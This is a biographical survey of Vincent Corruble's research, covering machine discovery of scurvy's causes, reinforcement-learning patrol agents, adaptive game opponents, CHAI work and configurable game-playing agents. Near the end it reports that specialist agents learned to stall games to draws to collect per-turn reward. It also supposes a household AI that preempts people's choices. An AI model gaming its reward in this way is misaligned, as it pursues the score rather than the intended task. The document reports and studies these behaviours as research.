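# Vincent Corruble: a career in machine learning, agents and AI safety

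## Education and early work on machine discovery, 1993–2000

Vincent Corruble is a computer scientist whose research runs from machine learning and scientific discovery through multi-agent systems to AI safety. Corruble is Associate Professor of Artificial Intelligence at Sorbonne University in Paris, according to a short OECD profile.

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. A multi-agent system puts several agents in the same environment, where they must cooperate, compete or coordinate. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The reward function scores the agent's behaviour and so defines what the agent learns to pursue. AI safety is research and policy aimed at preventing harm from AI systems, including systems that pursue goals people did not intend. LIP6, where Corruble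 works, is a computer science laboratory run jointly by Sorbonne Université and the French research agency CNRS.

Corruble's work in the 1990s mostly belonged to another field, machine discovery: the use of programs to find scientific regularities or explanations in data.

### Training and first posts

Corruble earned an engineering degree at Ecole Centrale de Lille, a master's in systems engineering at the University of Virginia, and a doctorate in AI at Université Pierre et Marie Curie (UPMC, or Paris 6), which later became part of Sorbonne Université. He then held postdoctoral posts in South Africa, the United States and the United Kingdom before returning to UPMC as a faculty member. This sequence comes from *Vincent Corruble*, a biography from the International Association of Privacy Professionals.

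By 1993 Corruble was publishing from LAFORIA, a laboratory at Paris 6, with Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who had written the learning program central to their joint work. *Induction and the discovery of the causes of scurvy* (Corruble and Ganascia, 1997) cites a 1996 work by Corruble, *Une approche inductive de la découverte en médecine* (an inductive approach to discovery in medicine), whose subtitle gives scurvy and leprosy as the two cases. Its title and year fit a doctoral thesis, though the reference does not label it as one.

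There is only slight evidence for the South African post. The company directory The Org's page *Vincent Corruble* lists the University of the Witwatersrand, in Johannesburg, among his previous employers. The British post is better documented. In November 1998 Corruble was a Research Fellow in computing science at the University of Aberdeen, and he signed a call for papers from there.

### Trees, networks and readable rules

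One of Corruble's earliest publications, listed in the CSAuthors bibliography *Vincent Corruble*, appeared in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in 1993. It compared decision trees with backpropagation neural networks on multimodal classification problems. In classification, a program learns from labelled examples how to assign new ones to classes. A decision tree applies a sequence of tests to an example's features until it reaches a class. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums, and backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A class is multimodal when its members form several separate clusters. Handwritten sevens, for example, can form one cluster with a crossbar and another without. A single simple boundary often fails to enclose such a class, which makes it a fair test for both methods.

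Anyone can also read a small decision tree as a list of IF–THEN rules, whereas a table of network weights is hard to interpret by itself. This was important for the medical studies that followed, because Corruble and Ganascia wanted to compare a program's conclusions with those of physicians of the past.

### Why the cause of scurvy took so long to find

Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C. It killed more than a million people, most of them at sea. Physicians proposed dozens of theories about it from the 17th century to the 20th. The best-known investigator was the Scottish physician James Lind. Weber and De Vreese (2005), two philosophers of science at Ghent University, write that Lind compared six popular treatments aboard HMS *Salisbury* in 1747, in what is generally considered the first controlled trial in clinical science. Yet Lind still believed damp air was the main predisposing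 cause of the disease.

Corruble and Ganascia (1993), in *Discovery of the Causes of Scurvy*, distinguished between explanatory and descriptive theories of the disease. An explanatory theory was not possible without the concept of a vitamin, a chemical that has large effects in tiny quantities, and nobody had that concept before the 20th century. A descriptive theory had only to state the conditions under which scurvy appears. Sailors had known the value of fresh fruit and vegetables since the 15th century, so it is harder to understand why an agreed description also came late. The two researchers gave the old evidence to a learning program to see what that evidence supported.

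Corruble and Ganascia took 25 cases, dating from 1602 to 1810, from a French medical encyclopedia of 1880. They chose an old source because its contributors wrote before anyone knew the cause of the disease. They coded each case with up to ten features: year, place, land or sea, temperature, humidity, hygiene, quantity of food, variety of food, presence of fresh fruit and vegetables, and severity of the disease on a scale from 0 (none) to 5. They left missing information blank. Some of the cases described remission, and these provided the negative examples that a program of this kind needs to learn.

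The program was Ganascia's CHARADE. It first adds to each case whatever follows logically from the description, a step called saturation. For example, if hygiene was average or worse, it was also good or worse. CHARADE then searches combinations of features for IF–THEN rules. In the mode that Corruble and Ganascia used, a single counterexample eliminates a rule. A rule "covers" every case that meets its IF part, and the program discards rules that cover too few.

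Unlike a standard decision-tree program such as ID3, which is finished with a case once it has classified it, CHARADE goes on looking for other rules that fit the same case. This takes more computation, but it allows CHARADE to keep several rival explanations of one outbreak, which was useful for studying rival medical theories.

### A rule from four cases

Four of the 25 cases are enough to show the induction at work.

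| Case | Setting | Fresh produce | Variety of diet | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | At sea, California, 1602–1604 | No | Average or less | 3 or more |
| 6 | On land, California, 1602–1604 | Yes | Average or more | 0 |
| 7 | At sea, 1720–1730 | No | Not recorded | 2 to 3 |
| 8 | At sea, 1720–1730 | Yes | Not recorded | 0 |

Suppose the program starts with cases 5 and 6. Being at sea, eating a monotonous diet and lacking fresh produce all occur with the disease, and these cases don't distinguish between them. In case 8 the crew was at sea and healthy, which rules out "IF at sea THEN severity is at least 2". "IF there is no fresh produce THEN severity is at least 2" holds for cases 5 and 7 and has no counterexample. The equivalent rule for a monotonous diet has no counterexample either, but it covers only case 5, because nobody recorded the variety of the diet in case 7.

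The opposite rule, "IF there is fresh produce THEN severity is 0", fits cases 6 and 8 but fails on case 17, a ship near the Cape of Good Hope in 1772 whose crew had fresh food and still suffered scurvy of severity 2. The conclusion therefore has to be weakened to "severity is at most 2". The weaker rule covers 13 of the 25 cases, and the rule about missing produce covers another 5. CHARADE produced both rules, among others, from the full set.

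### What the program found, and what it missed

CHARADE produced 12 rules without being given any medical knowledge. Five concerned the variety of the diet or fresh produce, four hygiene, two temperature and one the quantity of food. Corruble and Ganascia could match every rule to an explanation in the medical literature. Johann Bachström, for example, had called abstinence from vegetables "the only, the true, the first cause" of scurvy in 1734. Fresh produce ranked first by number of cases covered, with 18 of 25. A lack of it is the real cause of scurvy, and the researchers remarked that the program seemed to have done better than the scientists of past centuries.

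That comparison somewhat overstates the program's achievement. Corruble and Ganascia tried to keep their own knowledge of scurvy out of the coding, but somebody had already reduced each narrative to ten features, including a yes-or-no entry for fresh fruit and vegetables. An 18th-century physician had no such list of features, and deciding which details of a voyage belong on it is a large part of the discovery.

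The absence of damp air from the rules was more surprising, because Lind believed it caused scurvy and the contributors to the encyclopedia that supplied the cases apparently did too. The program did not find a simple rule that very damp air causes the disease because one counterexample in the coded data was enough to eliminate it. In case 20, from Kamchatka in 1787, the air was very humid, but the crew had fresh food, good hygiene and no scurvy. Corruble and Ganascia reasoned that if the evidence did not lead physicians to blame humidity, something the physicians already believed must have done so.

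### Adding the theory of blocked perspiration

Their candidate was a doctrine from Lind's time that historians of medicine had reconstructed. In this theory, the body's fluids naturally tend to go bad, and perspiration carries the corrupted fluids away. Damp air closes the pores, so the corrupted fluids stay inside and act as a poison. Acidic fruit helps because it acts on the fluids like a detergent. Fresh produce is therefore a remedy for the effects of damp, but a lack of it does not cause the disease.

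Corruble and Ganascia wrote the doctrine as axioms for the program. They had to add two concepts that no ship's surgeon could observe: the state of perspiration (normal, hard or blocked) and the state of the fluids (healthy or corrupted). Under these axioms, very humid air blocks perspiration, and blocked perspiration corrupts the fluids unless the patient eats fresh produce, which keeps them healthy. Another axiom was that a ship with average or poor hygiene is very humid. None of the axioms included the severity of scurvy, so the program still had to find the link to the disease in the cases.

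One new rule linked corrupted fluids to a severity of at least 2 and covered 9 cases. Another linked healthy fluids to a severity of at most 2 and covered 14. Together, these rules, based on the beliefs of the time, covered 23 of the 25 cases, while the true explanation covered 18. Humidity also appeared in the new rules. Corruble and Ganascia took the wider coverage as a sign of greater explanatory power, and suggested that this could be why physicians gave humidity priority over diet until the end of the 19th century.

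The paper prints the full list of 25 cases. Fresh produce is recorded as present or absent in 18 of them, and in those 18 the fluid rules and the simple dietary rules give the same verdicts. The fluid theory's whole five-case advantage comes from the other seven, which have no information about fresh produce. Case 24, from the first decade of the 19th century, is typical. It records scurvy of severity 3 on a ship with average or worse hygiene, but nothing about fresh produce or humidity, so the dietary rule cannot be applied. Under the fluid theory's axioms, the state of the ship implies very humid air, which implies blocked perspiration and therefore corrupted fluids, so the case counts as explained.

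This makes the result narrower than "greater explanatory power" suggests, though perhaps also more believable as history. The doctrine supplied missing details for poorly documented outbreaks but did not describe the well-documented ones any better. Physicians who relied on incomplete reports from distant ships had many such details to fill in. Even so, 25 cases from one encyclopedia can show only that such a mechanism is possible, not that it is what held Lind's contemporaries back.

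In machine learning, inductive bias is anything beyond the data, such as prior belief, that inclines a learner towards some conclusions over others. Corruble and Ganascia accepted that a learner usually needs some bias because there are too many possible rules to search without guidance. They objected to bias that stays implicit, as they thought it often does in medicine. Writing it down as axioms lets a researcher switch it on and off and compare the outcomes, as they did in the scurvy experiment.

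In the 1997 article, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, Corruble and Ganascia again found that induction simulated essential steps towards understanding the disease, and that a priori knowledge inherited from pre-clinical medicine reproduced the old errors. More broadly, they took these results as evidence that the social and cultural environment affects both how people draw inductive inferences and what they conclude.

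In *The Discovery of the Causes of Leprosy*, Corruble and Ganascia (1996) applied the same kind of reconstruction they had used for scurvy to a second disease. Their algorithm again simulated some essential steps in the progress of medical understanding, and reproduced the false reasoning of earlier centuries once they supplied assumptions, this time from archaic medicine. The leprosy study makes it less likely that the scurvy result came from a lucky choice of disease, but it is not an independent check, since the same two people designed both studies and chose which old beliefs to formalise.

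### From historical cases to working scientists

Corruble and Ganascia (1993), in *AID TO DISCOVERY IN MEDICINE USING FORMAL INDUCTION TECHNIQUES*, an article in the haematology journal *Blood Cells*, described knowledge discovery as a cycle of refinement in which the computer can play a central role. But a program that produces every rule that has no exceptions soon produces too many for anyone to read. Zucker, Corruble and colleagues (1994) worked on this problem in *DICE*. Their system combined CHARADE with another learning program, ENIGME. Bias had hindered discovery in the scurvy case, but this system used several biases chosen by the user to limit the number of patterns.

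At Aberdeen, Corruble worked with data from living patients. *The Analysis of Head Injury Data Using Decision Tree Techniques*, a 1999 conference paper he wrote with McQuatt, Andrews and two others, used decision trees to predict how patients with head injuries would fare. *Vincent Corruble*, his publication list in the French open archive HAL, includes a workshop paper from the same year on "collaborative knowledge discovery" with two programs named Pasteur and Filter.

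In 1998, Corruble was editing a special issue of the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies* on machine discovery with Derek Sleeman of Aberdeen and Raúl Valdés-Pérez of Carnegie Mellon University. In their call for papers (Corruble, 1998, *CFP*), the editors wrote that most discovery systems involved a human expert, chiefly to evaluate the hypotheses and new knowledge that the program proposed. They therefore described such systems as cooperative, at least "for the present", and the word "collaborative" reflected the same view.

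The issue came out in September 2000. According to the computer science bibliography dblp, it included a study of how scientists use controls when designing experiments, an article on what makes a result interesting in automated mathematics, and a paper on a program that generated explanations of processes in nuclear astrophysics.

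## Learning agents, games and teaching at LIP6, 2000–2015

On returning to Paris, Corruble became a maître de conférences, usually translated as associate professor. This is a civil-service position, one rank below professor, that combines teaching and research. The year of his appointment is not in his International Association of Privacy Professionals biography, but it came after November 1998, when he was still a research fellow in Aberdeen. According to the same biography, he joined LIP6's Multi-Agent Systems group in 2007, after his best-documented work on agents, which dates from 2004 to 2006.

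LIP6's *Document d'autoévaluation Équipe SMA*, which the group wrote for a national research evaluation in 2023–2024, lists Corruble, still a maître de conférences, among the group's eight permanent members at the end of 2022. It lists the habilitation (HDR), the French qualification to direct doctoral research, for two colleagues of the same rank but not for Corruble. A maître de conférences without it normally supervises a thesis jointly with someone who holds it.

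The group shares responsibility for ANDROIDE, a master's programme in distributed agents, robotics, operations research, interaction and decision-making. According to The Org, a company directory, Corruble teaches programming, data science, machine learning, introductory AI, AI for games, multi-agent simulation, and how agents learn and adapt. The directory also lists him as a board member of the Association Française pour l'Intelligence Artificielle, the French AI association, and as holding a visiting position at the Universidade Federal de Pernambuco in Recife, Brazil. It gives no dates for either role and is weak evidence for both, though the publications support the Brazilian connection.

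### From discovery to agents

Corruble changed fields gradually. The HAL publication list includes a November 2000 symposium paper on strategies for wargame simulations, two months after the special issue on machine discovery came out. In 2002 and 2003 Corruble worked on recommender systems and on finding patterns in how visitors move through a website. Two of the recommender papers appeared at the Brazilian Symposium on Artificial Intelligence. As late as 2008, *A Framework for Knowledge Discovery in a Society of Agents* combined scientific discovery with the newer work on agents.

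### Patrolling a map

Patrolling a building means returning to every room often enough that none goes unseen for long. Robots that monitor an area, software that checks a computer network for faults, and characters in video games face the same task. An AI and games group at Recife's Centro de Informática began studying patrolling in 2002, according to *Negociação em Sistemas Multiagentes para Patrulhamento* (Menezes, 2006), a master's dissertation from the group. Geber Ramalho, who co-supervised the dissertation, co-wrote both the patrolling and the game-balancing papers with Corruble.

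The Recife researchers represented the map as a graph. Each place to visit is a node, and each route between two places is an edge, which has a length in later versions. The idleness of a node is the number of time steps since an agent last visited it. The idleness of the graph is the average over all nodes at one moment, and averaging that over a whole run gives a score for the patrol. A second score, worst idleness, is the longest that any node went unvisited during the run. Lower scores are better.

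For example, a single agent patrols four rooms in a row, A, B, C and D, each one step from the next. It walks back and forth between A and D without stopping. Once the patrol settles into a regular cycle, the idleness of each room is as follows.

| Step | Agent in | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
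| 3 | D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | C | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | B | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With one agent making the round trip, average idleness is about 1.83 and worst idleness is 5. The effect of adding a second agent depends on how the two coordinate. If they walk side by side, both numbers stay the same. If they make the same round trip three steps apart, the average falls to 0.67 and the worst to 2. If one shuttles between A and B while the other shuttles between C and D, the average is 0.5 and the worst is 1.

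### Learning to patrol

Hugo Santana, Ramalho, Corruble and Bohdana Ratitch let the agents learn this coordination for themselves in *Multi-Agent Patrolling with Reinforcement Learning* (2004). They presented the paper at AAMAS, the main international conference on multi-agent systems. Lauri's survey of patrolling methods, *Etat de l'art des stratégies multi-agents de patrouille* (2005), describes the design.

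Each agent treats patrolling as a Markov decision process, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action. The agent acts by choosing an edge leading out of its current node. The state records where the agent is, which edge it arrived by, which neighbouring node has gone longest without a visit and which was visited most recently. Santana and colleagues called this version the Black-Box Learner Agent because the agents do not communicate explicitly. In the Gray-Box version, agents can announce their next moves, and the state also includes the neighbouring nodes that other agents intend to visit. Lauri counts about 10,000 possible states in the Black-Box version and about 200,000 in the Gray-Box version.

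These numbers are small for the problem because the state leaves out a lot of information. It records which neighbour has waited longest, but not how long the wait was. This keeps the table of states short enough to learn from.

The learning method was Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the long-run reward for every pair of state and action and corrects it after each move:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next state − old estimate)

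Here α sets the size of the correction, and γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the agent in the table is in room B at step 1, and moving to C will bring a reward of 4. If the old estimate for that move is 2, the best estimate from C onwards is 5, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, then the new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × (4 + 0.9 × 5 − 2) = 2.65. After many such corrections, the agent picks the move with the highest estimate.

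The hard part is choosing the reward. A natural candidate is a node's idleness when an agent reaches it. This gives the 4 for C, which has waited three steps and will have waited four on arrival. Without discounting, though, the total reward doesn't distinguish a good patrol from a bad one. The single agent in the table collects 2, 4, 6, 2, 4 and 6 in one round trip, 24 in all. The two agents that split the row collect 2 on each of their twelve arrivals, also 24, though their average idleness is less than a third as high. The totals match because idleness accumulates at the same rate whatever the agents do, and any patrol that keeps returning everywhere eventually collects nearly all of it. The discount γ solves this by favouring early collection, so that the team that collects the most discounted idleness also leaves the least on the map.

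That equivalence holds for the team's total, but each agent learns from its own reward. Santana and colleagues developed two reward models, "selfish utility" and "wonderful life utility". Selfish utility rewards an agent for what its own visits achieve, even if a teammate was about to make the same visit. Wonderful life utility rewards an agent for the difference between the team's result and the result the team would have had without that agent. The term comes from the theory of collectives and alludes to the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, whose hero sees the world as it would be without him. If two agents reach room D together after six steps without a visit, selfish utility can give each of them a reward of 6, while wonderful life utility gives each of them nothing for the visit because the other agent would have visited the room anyway.

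### How the learners compared

*Recent Advances on Multi-agent Patrolling* (Almeida, Ramalho and colleagues, 2004), which Corruble co-wrote, compared the learning agents with the other patrolling methods developed by then. According to Lauri, the experiment tested seven methods on six maps, including a corridor, a grid, a circular route and a group of islands. Teams of 5 or 15 agents patrolled for 15,000 steps, and the researchers measured worst idleness, running each experiment ten times from different starting nodes.

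| Method | How an agent chooses where to go | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single Cycle | All agents follow one closed route, spaced apart | Best in 11 of the 12 combinations of map and team size |
| Heuristic Pathfinder Cognitive Coordinated | A coordinator weighs idleness against distance | Joint second with 5 agents |
| Gray-Box Learner, selfish reward | Q-learning from nearby information | Joint second with 5 agents |
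| Heuristic Pathfinder Two-shots Bidder | Agents auction nodes to one another | Level with the two methods above with 15 agents |
| Heuristic Pathfinder Mediated Trade Bidder | Agents trade nodes through a mediator | Behind the three leading methods |
| Conscientious Reactive | Each agent goes to the neighbour that it has itself left longest | Among the two worst |
| Cognitive Coordinated | A coordinator assigns idle nodes without regard to distance | Among the two worst |

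The winning method involved no learning. Yann Chevaleyre had proved that patrolling with one agent is equivalent to a variant of the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour through a set of places. Once a program has found a good tour, the agents only have to spread out along it. The one case where this method did not win was the islands map with 15 agents. The four-room example suggests a reason. Splitting the row between the two agents worked better there than sending both round the whole of it, and the same is probably true of clusters of nodes with long crossings between them.

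The contest also suited a fixed route because the maps never changed during a run. Lauri expected the Single Cycle method to struggle where the environment changes, where a map has thousands of nodes or where some regions need more attention than others. Intruders can also easily predict the movements of guards who repeat the same circuit. The learners needed only local information and adapted well as the team grew, but training took on the order of ten million iterations, which Lauri thought could be impractical on large graphs.

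Menezes raised a related objection, that the group's earlier studies had all used maps of fewer than a hundred nodes and that several of the methods needed training or tuning for each map. Menezes proposed agents that divide the nodes among themselves by auction, with no training, and tried them on maps of up to 500 nodes. In the dissertation, Menezes reports results that were steadier and substantially better than those of earlier methods.

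Corruble returned to patrolling in 2011 and 2012 with papers on "open" systems, in which agents can join or leave during the task. One used auctions, as Menezes had. Another drew on social choice, the theory of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Researchers elsewhere continued the reinforcement-learning approach. In *Robust Multi-agent Patrolling Strategies Using Reinforcement Learning* (2014), Lauri and Abderrafiaa Koukam kept the basic formulation of Santana and colleagues but redefined the state and the reward, and improved substantially on the original in several combinations of map and team size. This suggests that the state and the reward were the weakest parts of the 2004 design.

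The Multi-Agent Systems group at LIP6 still lists patrolling among the coordination problems on its *Research* page. In *Idleness Estimation for Distributed Multiagent Patrolling*, Othmani-Guibourg, Farges and El Fallah-Seghrouchni (2023) trained agents to estimate how long places had gone unvisited. They improved the resulting patrols by adding some randomness to the agents' decisions and letting the agents interact.

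### Opponents that match the player

A learning agent in a competitive game normally plays as well as it can, which makes it a poor opponent for a beginner. Fixed difficulty settings only partly solve this problem because they don't adjust as the player improves. In *Automatic Computer Game Balancing* (2005), Gustavo Andrade, Ramalho, Santana and Corruble used reinforcement learning to keep the contest even, and tested the method in a fighting game called Knock'em.

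Their method separates learning from choosing moves. The agent first learns the value of each move by standard reinforcement learning. During play, a "challenge function" estimates the current player's level, and the agent uses that estimate when choosing a move. *Challenge-Sensitive Action Selection* (2005), a longer account, presents this as a way for software to deal with users who differ in skill and learning speed.

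For example, suppose that in some position a fighter has five possible moves, with learned values of 9, 7, 4, 2 and 0. An ordinary learner always plays the move worth 9. A balancing agent might start with the move worth 4 and check from time to time how much health each fighter has left. It then switches to the move worth 2 if the human is losing badly, or to the move worth 7 if the human is winning easily.

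An agent that ranks all its moves can become harder to beat as soon as the player improves, without learning anything new. If the designers had instead changed the reward so that the agent learned to produce close fights, an agent trained against beginners would have had no strong moves to use against a better player. The weakness of ranking is that a low score does not distinguish a move that is slightly too cautious from one that is pointless. An opponent that punches the air to let a beginner catch up may be even less fun than one that wins.

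Evenly matched fights are only a proxy for enjoyment. *Dynamic Game Balancing* (2006), which Corruble co-wrote with Andrade, Ramalho and A. Gomes, therefore reports a study in which human players evaluated several approaches to balancing. The results indicated that adaptive approaches were more effective at satisfying players. The paper also describes the difficulties of measuring satisfaction in games and the lessons from the attempt, so the finding is best read as encouraging. It supports adaptation in general more firmly than any one way of adapting.

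### Large strategy games

Unlike a fighter, who chooses among a handful of moves, the commander of an army gives orders to every unit at once. With 20 units and 10 possible orders for each, a single turn has 10 to the power of 20 combinations, far too many for a table of estimates like the one in the patrolling work. Corruble worked on this problem from the 2000 symposium paper onwards. A 2004 workshop paper dealt with bootstrapping, or how to get learning started in so large a space, and one from 2005 dealt with generating suitable representations for the learner. If a program groups the 20 units into four formations, for instance, the combinations fall to 10,000, but it can no longer use plans that need units in the same formation to do different things. The CSAuthors bibliography lists a 2009 journal article on STRADA, an adaptive approach to modern strategy games, and a conference paper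 that extended it to ORTS, a real-time strategy game for AI research. Two more papers from 2009 concern "cross-map transfer". A program that has learned to hold a particular bridge can't apply this to a map without that bridge unless it also has a more abstract idea, such as a narrow crossing. In 2011 Corruble was still combining reinforcement learning with several levels of abstraction.

### Emotions and social relations

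Non-player characters, the game characters controlled by a computer, often respond to a player in the same way whatever has happened between them. From 2005 Corruble published on dialogue agents, and in 2007 on characters whose conversation took account of experience, emotion and personality. He then studied how relations between characters change over time, which led to a 2009 article in *IEEE Transactions on Computational Intelligence and AI in Games* on the dynamics of emotions and social relations. A later model, COR-E, was based on the psychological theory of conservation of resources, according to which people try to acquire and protect what they value, such as possessions, status or relationships, and feel stress when they lose it or might lose it. This makes programming easier, because a character can react to a threatened loss without a separate rule for every named emotion. Corruble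 and his co-authors published evaluations of COR-E in 2012 and 2013, and in 2014 they tested whether characters that anticipate events seem more believable.

### Simulated city populations

A simulated city can need so many inhabitants that a computer soon runs out of time if it works out every decision in full. In a 2011 AAMAS paper, Corruble and colleagues applied a "dynamic level of detail", an idea familiar from computer graphics, where distant objects are drawn more crudely than near ones. A city simulation can model people individually where the detail matters and more coarsely elsewhere, and change the level as it runs. Splitting a coarse group back into individuals is difficult because each member needs a position and a purpose that fit what the group has been doing. A 2013 paper dealt with a "mesoscopic" representation, between the individual and the crowd. Another, from 2012, added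 a cognitive module to the part of the program that makes the inhabitants' decisions. HAL also lists a 2011 patent for a multi-agent simulation system.

Between 2011 and 2015 Corruble also published on agents that supervise distributed systems when communication between the parts is unreliable or resource-intensive. CSAuthors lists no further publications until a 2020 survey chapter on AI for games.

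## The visit to Berkeley and later work on rewards, 2019–2025

In 2019 Corruble visited the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, directs the centre. CHAI (2019) announced the three-month visit on 30 May and named two projects that Corruble would be "continuing" there, so he had presumably begun both in Paris.

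### Two questions at CHAI

One project was about the dangers of an AI that "anticipates, satisfies, preempts all human needs and desires", whereas much of AI safety deals with systems that pursue something people did not want. For example, a household assistant might order food before anyone is hungry, answer invitations and pick the children's school. Even if it chose as well as the family would have, the family could lose the habit of choosing and the ability to notice if the assistant got worse.

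"Preempts" is probably the most troubling of the three verbs. If a system acts before a person has formed a wish, nobody can check its prediction, because the person never made the choice that would have tested it. CHAI's one-sentence description does not mention any of these risks, so this is only one reading of the question.

The other project was to simulate how ethical values emerge in a society of learning agents. Suppose two agents can each share or grab. If both share, each gets 3 points, and if both grab, each gets 1. If only one grabs, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Agents that meet only once will learn to grab, since grabbing gets more points whatever the other does, but agents that meet repeatedly and remember how others treated them may learn to share without being programmed to.

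Deciding when such a habit counts as an ethical value is harder. An agent may share only because it would lose future partners if it grabbed. A researcher could move it to a population where grabbing doesn't drive partners away and see whether it still shares, or whether it gives up some reward to punish those who grab.

Neither project seems to have led to a publication. No title in HAL or in the CSAuthors bibliography, which runs to 2025, matches either one. Such lists usually leave out talks, drafts and student projects, so the work may have gone further than they show.

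Corruble has been a research affiliate of CHAI since the visit, according to his biography from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. The biography describes AI safety as a major interest, and one of the two concerns it gives is how agents and humans can develop safe cooperation and trust over time. A person needs to trust a program enough to take its good advice, but not so much that they stop checking it. Time matters because a program can earn trust on easy tasks and then fail on a hard one.

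The other concern is "what do we gain and lose as individuals and as a society" when machines make more of our decisions, whether mundane or critical. This is close to the CHAI project on an all-providing AI, but it also covers the gains and applies to ordinary software. For instance, a navigation app saves each driver time, but drivers forget the routes and a quiet street fills with traffic.

### One agent, many styles of play

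Corruble's publications from 2021 to 2023 were about reinforcement learning, mostly in games. In June 2020 Pierre Le Pelletier de Woillemont, an employee of the game company Ubisoft, began a doctorate at LIP6. According to the records of the Paris doctoral school EDITE, Corruble was his supervisor and Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni was his thesis director. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and Corruble wrote the resulting papers on play styles with Rémi Labory of Ubisoft.

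Game studios want programs that can test a level the way different people would play it, because a level may be easy for a cautious player and nearly impossible for one who charges in. The usual method is to write a reward function for each style of play and train a separate agent on it, so an agent must be retrained whenever a designer changes a number in its reward function. In *Configurable Agent With Reward As Input*, Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2021) trained a single agent, CARI, to play in any of the styles.

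Their test game was a turn-based battle on a board of 20 by 20 squares. The agent controls three heroes, who can move, shoot, stab and raise a shield, against five enemies, and the game is a draw after ten turns. The reward is a weighted sum:

reward = r₁ × event₁ + r₂ × event₂ + … + r₇ × event₇

The seven events are stabbing an enemy, shooting one, hitting cover with a shot, blocking an attack with a shield, taking damage, the distance between the heroes at the end of a turn, and winning. Each coefficient r sets how much an event is worth, and a negative coefficient makes the event a penalty.

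The researchers first gave each coefficient a range, such as −1 to 3 for a stab and 0 to 20 for a win. At the start of every training game, the program draws a random value from each range and adds the seven values to the agent's description of the board. The agent plays the whole game with those values and uses the resulting rewards to adjust its neural network. After training, a designer can enter any seven values and the agent plays accordingly.

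A turn with one stab and two successful shots earns 1 if a stab is worth 3 and a shot −1, but 4 if a stab is worth −1 and a shot 2.5. These rewards would appear contradictory to an agent that observed only the board. CARI also observes the coefficients, so the reward no longer changes for reasons hidden from it, and the task is still a Markov decision process like the one in the patrolling work.

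For comparison, the researchers trained seven specialists, each with one fixed reward. They trained every model for 15 hours on a single computer. The specialists and CARI then played 500 randomly generated games in each style.

| Style | Measure of the style | Specialist | CARI | Specialist's wins | CARI's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Stabs per game | 13.8 | 13.7 | 53% | 45% |
| Sniper | Shots per game | 12.2 | 12.4 | 77% | 67% |
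| Grouped | Distance between heroes | 3.0 | 4.8 | 44% | 72% |
| Scattered | Distance between heroes | 17.9 | 16.6 | 26% | 41% |
| Safe | Health lost by heroes | 63% | 50% | 61% | 88% |
| Damage | Health lost by enemies | 93% | 97% | 75% | 82% |
| Win only | Games won | 89% | 92% | 89% | 92% |

With 15 hours of training instead of 105, CARI won more often than the specialist in five of the seven styles and less often in the other two, Contact and Sniper. Its Grouped team kept a looser formation than the specialist's, so some of the extra wins may have come from following the style less strictly. Each figure comes from one trained model, and reinforcement learning results can vary between training runs. A hand-written program for the Contact style, of the kind studios often use, won only 21% of its games.

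*Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026), a later paper by other researchers, reports similar results. Its single agent plays in whichever style a user requests, and specialists trained on one style do not always beat it.

The Grouped and Scattered specialists earned a reward at the end of every turn based on the distance between the heroes, and they drew 38% and 48% of their games respectively. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues thought the specialists had learned to let the game run to its limit because the extra turns brought more reward than a win. With the Grouped coefficients, CARI drew only 14% of its games. The researchers attributed this to its training on many different rewards, including some that made winning very valuable, which had taught it to collect both the turn-by-turn reward and the reward for winning.

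They also ran 20,000 games with random coefficients. CARI's behaviour changed gradually with the coefficients, even somewhat outside the ranges used in training. A designer can therefore ask for a player halfway between a Sniper and a Contact fighter, which is probably closer to how most people play.

### Targets from real players

CARI used no human data, so its styles might not have included those of real players. It was also hard to find the coefficients that would reproduce a particular person's play, a weakness that *UBCL* (2025), a later paper on controllable game agents, also points out. In *Automated Play-Testing Through RL Based Human-Like Play-Styles Generation*, Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2022) therefore introduced a new agent, CARMI, which replaced the coefficients with targets.

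Thirty people played ten levels of an expanded version of the game, and the researchers kept the data from 25 players. They needed only summary figures for each game, such as shots per turn, which studios can collect cheaply during production. They used seven levels for training and two for testing.

The targets are relative to other players. If players average 2 shots per turn on a level, with a standard deviation of 0.5, a target of +1 means 2.5 shots. On another level, where the average is 3 and the standard deviation is 1, the same target means 4 shots. This lets a designer ask how a keen shooter would play a level that no human has tried. During a game, the agent gains reward when its figures move closer to the targets and loses reward when they move away. At the end, it receives a penalty equal to the remaining distance.

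On the two unseen levels, the players' win rate rose from 88% to 95%, and CARMI's rose from 68% to 74%. The researchers had also sorted the players into three clusters by style. One cluster's win rate fell from 87% to 75% on the new levels, and CARMI's fell from 67% to 52% when it imitated that cluster. An agent trained only to win scored 33% on both sets of levels, so its win rate did not reflect these changes.

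So CARMI predicted whether difficulty would rise or fall, but not how often people would win. The evidence for the third cluster is weak, since the players' 75% has a margin of error of 25 points. On the training levels, CARMI's overall spread of styles was much closer to the players' than CARI's was, but on the new levels it was hardly any closer.

Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues claimed to reproduce human play styles, as measured by the summary figures, but did not claim to reproduce human behaviour. They warned that in a long strategy game an agent could gather the right amount of resources in a way no player would, which could mislead the designers. They suggested adding more measures, and more varied ones, to make this less likely.

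### Learning the reward itself

Adding measures means deciding how much each should count. *Adversarial Imitation Learning On Aggregated Data* (Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car with ten measures, nine for speed and one for safety. If all ten count equally, an agent can score well by focusing only on speed.

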